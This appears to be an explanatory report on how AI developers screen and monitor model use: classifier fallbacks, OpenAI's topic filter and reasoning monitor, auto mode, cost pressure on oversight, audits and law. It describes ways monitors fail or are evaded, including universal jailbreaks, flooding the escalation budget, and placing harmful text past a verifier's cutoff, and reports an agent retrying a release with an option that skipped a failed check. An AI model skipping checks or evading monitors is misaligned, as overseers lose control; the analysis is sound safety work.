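| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

All these models refuse attempts to extract their hidden reasoning, with no fallback.

Sending flagged requests to a fallback model protects against misuse only while that model is too weak to provide dangerous help. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. As models improve, an operator using this design has to keep an older model available or find a different way to handle flagged requests.

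The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can switch the conversation to the weaker model. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back, and it may return to the weaker model if the flagged text is still present. One false alarm can therefore affect many later answers.

Anthropic's billing rules offer some indication of how often these false alarms occur. Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers for biology, reasoning extraction and language-model development block before any answer appears, because its false alarm rates are lowest in those areas. It does not charge for early cybersecurity blocks, and it tells Fable users to expect frequent fallbacks even on routine security work. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, because an automated search that needs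 hundreds of thousands of queries becomes more expensive if the attacker also has to pay for the failed ones.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage safeguard that screens users' messages, calls to outside tools and the model's answers. A fast classifier first checks whether the text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model identifies the kind of biological threat, if any, and determines whether the user may see the text.

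Filtering by topic is easier than estimating risk because it doesn't require judging intent. But the topic filter sends both a pupil's question about photosynthesis and a request for help with a pathogen to the reasoning model.

OpenAI later built the same kind of check for cybersecurity. The table gives the results from the GPT-5 card and from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the check was right to flag:

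| Check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Biology topic filter | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Cybersecurity topic filter | Over 90% | Not given |
| Cybersecurity reasoning monitor, user prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cybersecurity reasoning monitor, model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The product of the two biology recalls, about 80%, isn't the recall of the whole system. The topic filter's recall is for biology in general, and a plainly worded request about a pathogen may be easier to recognise as biology than an average biology message. The reasoning monitor's recall comes from deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor probably does better on ordinary harmful requests, and could do worse against someone who has studied it.

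Precision depends on the share of test cases that are harmful. If a tenth of the cybersecurity responses in the test were harmful, a precision of 24.1% would mean the monitor flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. Precision would probably be lower on live traffic, where harm is much rarer.

Testers hired to defeat the cybersecurity monitor found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours. In a separate exercise, other testers found 132 harmful prompts or responses that the monitor should have blocked. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, and it succeeded within 200 attempts on 77.8% of the requests in a test set that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI judged that it did not have to delay the launch over these results, because the monitor was one of several safeguards.

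OpenAI has also changed how it handles flagged traffic. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, much like Fable 5's fallback to Opus. A month later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) announced that OpenAI no longer used this kind of fallback for cybersecurity. The company now blocks individual messages in some settings and acts against accounts that accumulate too many flags.

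### The arrangement for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI rates at its highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stronger version of the same two-tier check. The topic filter now combines classifiers that read the model's activations with an updated version of the older classifier, and a flag from any of them sends the message to the reasoning monitor. A harmful message has to get past every classifier to avoid the monitor, but the monitor also receives every classifier's false alarms.

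For higher-risk uses, further activation classifiers run while the model writes. If one flags possible harm, the user's screen stops updating while a separate check examines the text. If that check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer; otherwise, the answer continues. A false alarm therefore only delays the answer, and the user never sees harmful text that the classifier catches in time. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one.

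Safeguards also vary in strictness depending on who is asking. OpenAI has the model refuse a wider range of security requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and allows more of them from vetted researchers. By Bayes' theorem, it makes sense to treat even identically worded requests differently. If harmful requests are 100 times as common among flagged accounts, the same message has about 100 times the odds of being harmful when a flagged account sends it.

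A separate monitor checks whether the agent itself is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data that the user wanted to keep. It examines both the model's reasoning and its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that covering all tool use by outside customers has a "significant compute cost". One older programming interface, in which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time, is exempt. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause it, but some harm may occur first. Auto mode checks each action before it happens, so the user has to wait for the check.

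The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99%. A stricter boundary could account for both changes even if the system were no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The same uncertainty applies to Fable 5. But OpenAI published both rates, so readers can compare the increase in correct refusals with the increase in mistaken ones.

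### Miss rates and guarantees

The published miss rates for these systems come from very different kinds of data:

| System | Miss rate | Harmful cases in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 17% | 52 real overeager actions |
| Auto mode | 5.7% | 1,000 artificial data leaks |
| Auto mode, strengthened | 7% | Apollo's artificial attacks |
| OpenAI's biology monitor | 16.2% | Selected difficult cases |
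| OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor | 22.2% of prompts, 11.2% of responses | Selected difficult cases |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 17.1% | Requests chosen by SecureBio |

The August announcement about Fable 5 is not in the table because it reports only the drop in fallbacks. The 17% for auto mode is the only rate based entirely on harmful cases from real use, and its sample is the smallest of those whose size is known.

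None of these reports offers a formal guarantee. If Anthropic had kept the 52 overeager actions out of its tuning, and future ones resembled them, the nine misses would support a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that auto mode misses at most about 28% of such actions. That would be a weak guarantee for someone who leaves an agent working overnight on a company's servers.

OpenAI's cybersecurity topic filter comes closest to the procedure described in the theory. OpenAI labelled a set of messages that resembled live traffic and set the threshold so that the filter caught at least 90% of those about cybersecurity. It does not report correcting the threshold for sampling error. With 1,000 labelled cybersecurity messages, a filter with exactly 90% recall would miss 100, but guaranteeing 90% recall with 95% confidence would allow only 84 misses. The labels were also synthetic, and they recorded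 whether a message was about cybersecurity, not whether it was harmful. Even a corrected threshold would therefore guarantee only the share of cybersecurity messages that reach the reasoning monitor, without limiting how many attacks the monitor lets through.

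## How cost pressure weakens oversight

An operator who certifies a threshold still has to pay for every check it triggers. Pressure to spend less can weaken oversight in four ways. The operator can raise the threshold until the escalations fit the budget, or replace a good risk signal with a cheaper one. Reviewers who see too many cases may start approving them by habit. Users and operators may add exemptions that let some actions skip the checks.

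### A fixed budget and growing traffic

Suppose the first check gives harmless requests scores that follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and harmful ones scores centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The operator can afford 500,000 escalations a day and escalates the requests with the highest scores. With 10 million requests a day, the threshold is 1.645. About 91% of harmful requests score above it, so the check misses about nine of the day's 100. (It is a weaker check than the one in the earlier example, which missed one.)

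Now traffic doubles, harmful requests double with it, and the budget stays the same. The threshold has to rise to 1.96, recall falls to about 85%, and the check misses about 30 harmful requests a day. The table continues the doubling:

| Requests per day | Share escalated | Recall | Harmful requests escalated | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5% | 91% | 91 | 9 |
| 20 million | 2.5% | 85% | 170 | 30 |
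| 40 million | 1.25% | 78% | 310 | 90 |
| 80 million | 0.625% | 69% | 554 | 246 |

If capacity had doubled along with traffic, the check would have missed about 18 requests a day. The higher threshold therefore accounts for about 12 of the 21 additional misses.

Most of the numbers an operator sees would improve after the first doubling. The false alarm rate would halve, and the second check would receive 170 harmful requests a day instead of 91 for the same money. Only the misses would get worse, and they don't appear in any routine report.

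Doubling the capacity would cost another $1,000 a day at $0.002 per check, plus about $5,000 in mistaken refusals at the prices used earlier. It would send about 12 more harmful requests a day to the second check. If each harmful request that gets through costs $10,000, the extra capacity is clearly worth paying for. λ would rise in the earlier budget formula, but an operator can leave the budget unchanged without ever calculating λ.

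How much recall falls depends on how the scores of harmful requests are distributed. If most score far above the threshold and the rest score like ordinary requests, raising the threshold from 1.645 to 1.96 changes recall little. An operator can measure the drop by comparing recall at both thresholds on the same labelled requests.

Such a budget rule also conflicts with risk control, because a rule that escalates the top 500,000 requests has no fixed threshold to certify, and a certificate for a threshold of 1.645 does not cover 1.96. An attacker can exploit the shifting threshold by sending 250,000 harmless requests worded to score very high. These use up half of the capacity and raise the threshold for everyone else to 1.96. The attack adds only 2.5% to traffic but lowers recall as much as doubling the traffic would.

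Safety checks run on the same chips that serve paying customers, so they are limited by computing capacity as well as by money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When chips are scarce, running the second check displaces work that a customer would have paid for.

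In their RADE framework, Abbas and colleagues warn of a more abrupt failure. A system near its resource limit may respond to heavy load by switching off a verifier or giving it less text to read, so they count spare capacity as part of the safety margin. Cutting the text can be as bad as switching the verifier off, since an attacker can place the harmful request after the point where the verifier stops reading.

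### A cheaper signal in place of a better one

An operator can also save money by using a cheaper first check while escalating the same number of requests. Suppose the cheaper check gives harmful requests scores centred on 2.5 instead of 3. If the operator still escalates 5% of 10 million requests, spending on the second check stays the same, but recall falls from 91% to 80% and misses rise from about nine a day to 20.

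If the operator instead holds recall at 91%, it has to escalate about 1.26 million requests a day with the cheaper signal, which adds about $1,500 to the cost of the second check. The replacement saves money only if it cuts the cost of the first check by more than that. The operator pays for a worse signal when the miss rate is fixed, but when the budget or false alarm rate is fixed, more harm gets through to other people, as with the free signal in the mathematics experiment.

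Developers can also make an existing checker cheaper to run by quantising it, which means storing its numbers with less precision. Abbas and colleagues point out that a tiny average loss of accuracy can be harmful if it falls on rare, severe cases. They suggest measuring the share of requests on which each new version of a system chooses a different outcome from the last, such as escalating instead of answering. For rare harms, developers need to calculate that share separately for each level of severity. The 100 harmful requests in the example make up 0.001% of traffic, so a compressed checker could miss all of them and still agree with the original on 99.999% of requests.

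### Approval by habit

When a check passes a case to a person, the scarce resource is that person's attention. Anthropic tested this in a study it published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

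The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a reviewer like these testers to auto mode would have helped very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's. Together, the two would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%.

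The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests for permission, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits the idea that people stop reading what they approve. But testers who click through quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 requests, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at a random point in the session. Fatigue also can't explain why the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even near the start.

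The testers' working conditions may explain some of that. They were not working on their own code, so an approval could not harm anything they cared about. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and may have thought their job was to finish the coding task. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also used the result to support a change to the product. It doesn't say how many different commands it used in the test. If there were only a few, auto mode's 89% is based on a much smaller sample than 1,053.

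Real users can do better than this, since employees refused some of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study is good evidence that asking for permission does not guarantee a careful review, but much weaker evidence of how often an engineer would approve a command that deletes the company's own database.

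Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and its earlier article put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous action and no others would approve 99.99%. Anthropic contrasts the 3% refusal rate for single actions with a 39% rate for plans the agent proposes, but people may refuse a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was known in advance.

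When an operator saves money by cutting reviewers, each remaining reviewer handles more cases and may miss more harmful ones out of habit. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of harmful cases among the first 50 each day and 5% after that. Two reviewers with 50 cases each catch 17% overall, while one reviewer with all 100 catches 11%. The wage bill halves, and the operator can still report that a person reviewed every case. Hiring better-qualified reviewers may not solve the problem, since Abbas and colleagues cite earlier research in which both experts and novices relied too much on automated suggestions.

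### Exemptions from checking

People who tire of approving actions can write rules that let the agent act without approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands this way, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has almost the same effect. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of users who let the agent run nearly anything is either about half or about a quarter.

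Some users remove the checks altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Some of these sessions may run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage, so the figure may overstate how much dangerous work goes unchecked.

Exempting sessions from a check reduces detection more when the check is good. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions and a quarter of sessions have no check, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions in checked sessions catches about 10% overall, a loss of less than four points. A classifier that catches 89% drops to 67%. A check that catches 60% and runs in every session catches as many dangerous actions as one that catches 80% but runs in only three quarters of sessions.

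Auto mode suspends broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so a rule the user wrote months ago for one tedious task may still take effect.

Agents can create exemptions too. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The classifier's default rules block this and also stop an agent from changing its own permissions. Without such rules, an agent that treats a check as an obstacle to its task could remove the check faster than a tired user could.

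### How cheap checks can widen oversight

Lower costs can also increase the amount of checking. In the example service, the second check costs $1,000 a day to run on 5% of traffic. A check that cost a twentieth as much per request could run on all traffic for the same money. It would not depend on a first check that fails to pass on some harmful requests.

The staged system catches about 87% of harmful requests if the second check catches 95% of those it receives, and it wrongly refuses about 5,000 requests a day. To match it, a single cheap check would have to catch the same share of harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 0.05%, because it sees all 10 million daily requests. If scores are normally distributed, its scores for harmful requests would have to average about 4.4. Making a weak signal cheaper does not achieve this, but a research advance might.

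Making a check less burdensome for users can have a larger effect than making it more accurate. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to skip the checks entirely. Any classifier is an improvement for someone who had been working with no checks. If careful reviewers catch 95% of dangerous commands and everyone else catches 13.6%, auto mode at 89% would catch more in total unless over 92% of users were careful, although the careful users would be less protected.

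Price matters as well as interruptions. When Anthropic announced the new default, it stopped charging users on several plans for the extra tokens the classifier uses, so those users no longer save money by turning it off. Anthropic now bears the cost, so it has a reason to make the classifier cheaper, either through better engineering or by checking less.

When oversight takes less effort, people may also delegate more. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though they may have been busier to begin with. If the agent takes 25% more actions, auto mode still lets through far fewer dangerous ones than the testers did. But if it replaces a reviewer who missed 5% of dangerous actions, the number that get through nearly triples.

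### Theories of organisational drift

Safety researchers studied this kind of pressure before language models existed. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes intolerable, or accidents happen. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid overwork, and both efforts tend to move work towards the accident boundary. People notice the first two boundaries every week, but they may notice the third only after somebody crosses it.

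Rasmussen thought that systems with several layers of defence were especially prone to this, because weakening one layer has no immediate effect while the others hold. A staged check has the same structure. A team that loosens the first check can reason that the second will catch what matters, but requests that pass the first check never reach the second.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how people come to accept the change. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in shuttle booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they and their managers came to regard that amount of damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and argued that most of those involved believed they were following the rules.

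The same reasoning can mislead an operator whose misses rise from nine to 30 a day. If one miss in 1,000 leads to harm that somebody traces to the service, about 41% of months will still pass without an incident. A team that raised the threshold and saw no incidents would have some reason to think the change was safe, and might raise it again.

In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), Erik Hollnagel argues that people constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency because they never have enough time for both. The shortcuts they take usually work, so they keep taking them. One common shortcut is to assume that somebody else has already checked, or will check later. On this view, telling reviewers to be more careful will not help much unless they also get fewer cases or more time.

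These theories fit the figures on allow-rules well, but they were developed to explain human work. Boredom doesn't affect a software threshold, which stays the same until somebody changes it, and the change leaves a record. The exception is a rule that escalates a fixed number of cases, because its threshold rises with traffic even if nobody decides to raise it.

The theories are also hard to refute, because weaker checks count as drift and stronger ones can be attributed to some opposing pressure. Google's researchers, for example, gave misses more weight after seeing how many attacks their probes let through. Some changes are ambiguous, like the drop in Fable 5's biology fallbacks. Anthropic's articles on auto mode document weakening oversight among users, not a company raising a threshold to save money. Testing whether companies do that would take several years of records on a company's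 thresholds, spending and miss rates.

### Limits that savings cannot override

An operator can resist the pressure by holding the miss rate fixed and letting the budget vary, as RADE does for severe harms. When traffic doubles in the example, the operator has to pay for a million escalations a day to keep recall at 91%. If the operator lacks the money or the chips, it has to limit traffic until it has them.

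A limit on the number of misses is much harder to meet. To keep misses at about nine a day after traffic doubles, recall has to rise to nearly 96%. That takes about 1.96 million escalations a day, almost four times the original number. Unless the checks improve, an operator who promises that growth will not increase total harm will have to increase spending on checks faster than the business grows.

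If a limit applies only to average harm, an operator can save money by weakening checks for the customers who pay least. Abbas and colleagues note that a system designed to maximise value will tend to spend more on requests that are worth more. They accept differences in speed or convenience but not in safety, and they want limits on severe harm to hold for low-value requests and for each affected group. Otherwise an operator could weaken the checks on free accounts, strengthen those on business accounts and report the same average.

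Auto mode has a limit like this on a small scale. Its classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and an organisation can add others that stay blocked even when an employee asks for them. The employee can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so the limit restricts the agent more than the employee.

### Blocking when a check fails to run

When the second check is overloaded, the operator must decide what happens to the requests waiting for it. In the example service, about 20,800 requests reach the second check in an hour, and about four of them are harmful. If the check is down for an hour, passing them all causes an expected loss of about $38,000 at the earlier prices, while refusing them all costs about $21,000. Refusing is the better choice here, but it would be the worse one if each wrong refusal cost $2 instead of $1.

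If the first check fails, blocking every request makes less sense, because the service would refuse about 417,000 requests an hour to stop four harmful ones. Sending them all to the second check would cost only about $830 but would take 20 times the usual capacity. An operator without that much spare capacity could delay the requests or send them to a less capable model.

Blocking requests while a check is down also gives the operator a commercial reason to keep the check running, because an outage loses customers. If requests passed instead, switching the check off would make the service faster and cheaper. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it applies a related rule and ends the process after repeated blocks.

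### Reserved audits and published miss rates

Random audits of passed requests can show that recall is falling, but they are easy to cut because they almost never find a miss. An operator can protect them with a separate budget, which has to grow with traffic. Auditing 95,000 passed requests a day would find about 2.6 misses a month before traffic doubles and 4.4 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the operator instead keeps auditing 1% of passed requests, which is 195,000 a day after traffic doubles, the audits would find about nine misses a month.

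All these figures depend on auditors recognising every harmful request they read. If they caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, they would find about one miss every three months before the doubling, and the operator would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of seven. The operator can measure the share that auditors catch by planting known harmful cases in the audit queue. With 100 planted cases, an estimate of around 50% would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

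Publishing the results makes it harder to weaken a check quietly. Abbas and colleagues propose that operators report how often failures occur at each level of severity, what share of cases people review, where escalated cases go, and how long they take to resolve. If reviewers start resolving cases in half the time while the number of cases doubles, they are probably reading less carefully.

A published miss rate can also mislead, because an operator under cost pressure could lower it by switching to easier test cases instead of improving the check. Operators should therefore state where the cases came from and whether they have changed since the last report. They should also publish the threshold and the share of traffic escalated alongside the miss rate, since a change in either can show how they reached that rate.

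### What the accord and state laws require

Outside auditors can verify such figures, and six AI companies have now promised to hire them. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, asks companies for four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

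In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the commitments Stan lists specifies a minimum recall or a minimum share of traffic to check. The internal standards could include such a minimum, but each company would set its own.

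State laws are binding, but they mostly concern assessment and disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws this way, along with parts of the European Union's AI Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois, unlike those two states, will also require large developers to undergo annual independent audits. The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

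LegiScan's summary of the Illinois law, *IL SB0315*, lists a published safety framework, reports before new models are deployed, and rules on auditors' access and the publication of their findings. It does not mention a minimum depth of checking. If auditors only verify that a company follows its own framework, a company whose framework allows 85% recall will pass with 85% recall.

Annual audits also leave long gaps. If the example operator stopped adding capacity just after an audit and traffic then doubled, the higher threshold would let through about 4,500 more harmful requests before the next audit.

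A legal minimum could apply to the compute used for checks or to their results. Gan mentions proposals to reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research, and a regulator could do the same for checks during use. But a compute minimum would penalise companies for making their checks more efficient. Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1% to compute, so a 10% minimum would make the company waste the difference.

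Requiring a minimum recall avoids this problem, as long as someone other than the company chooses the test. An auditor could keep a private set of harmful requests and run them through the live system without warning, including at the busiest hours, when a verifier is most likely to be off. With 500 requests in each test, the auditor would usually notice a fall from 91% to 85%, which is about three times the standard error of the difference.
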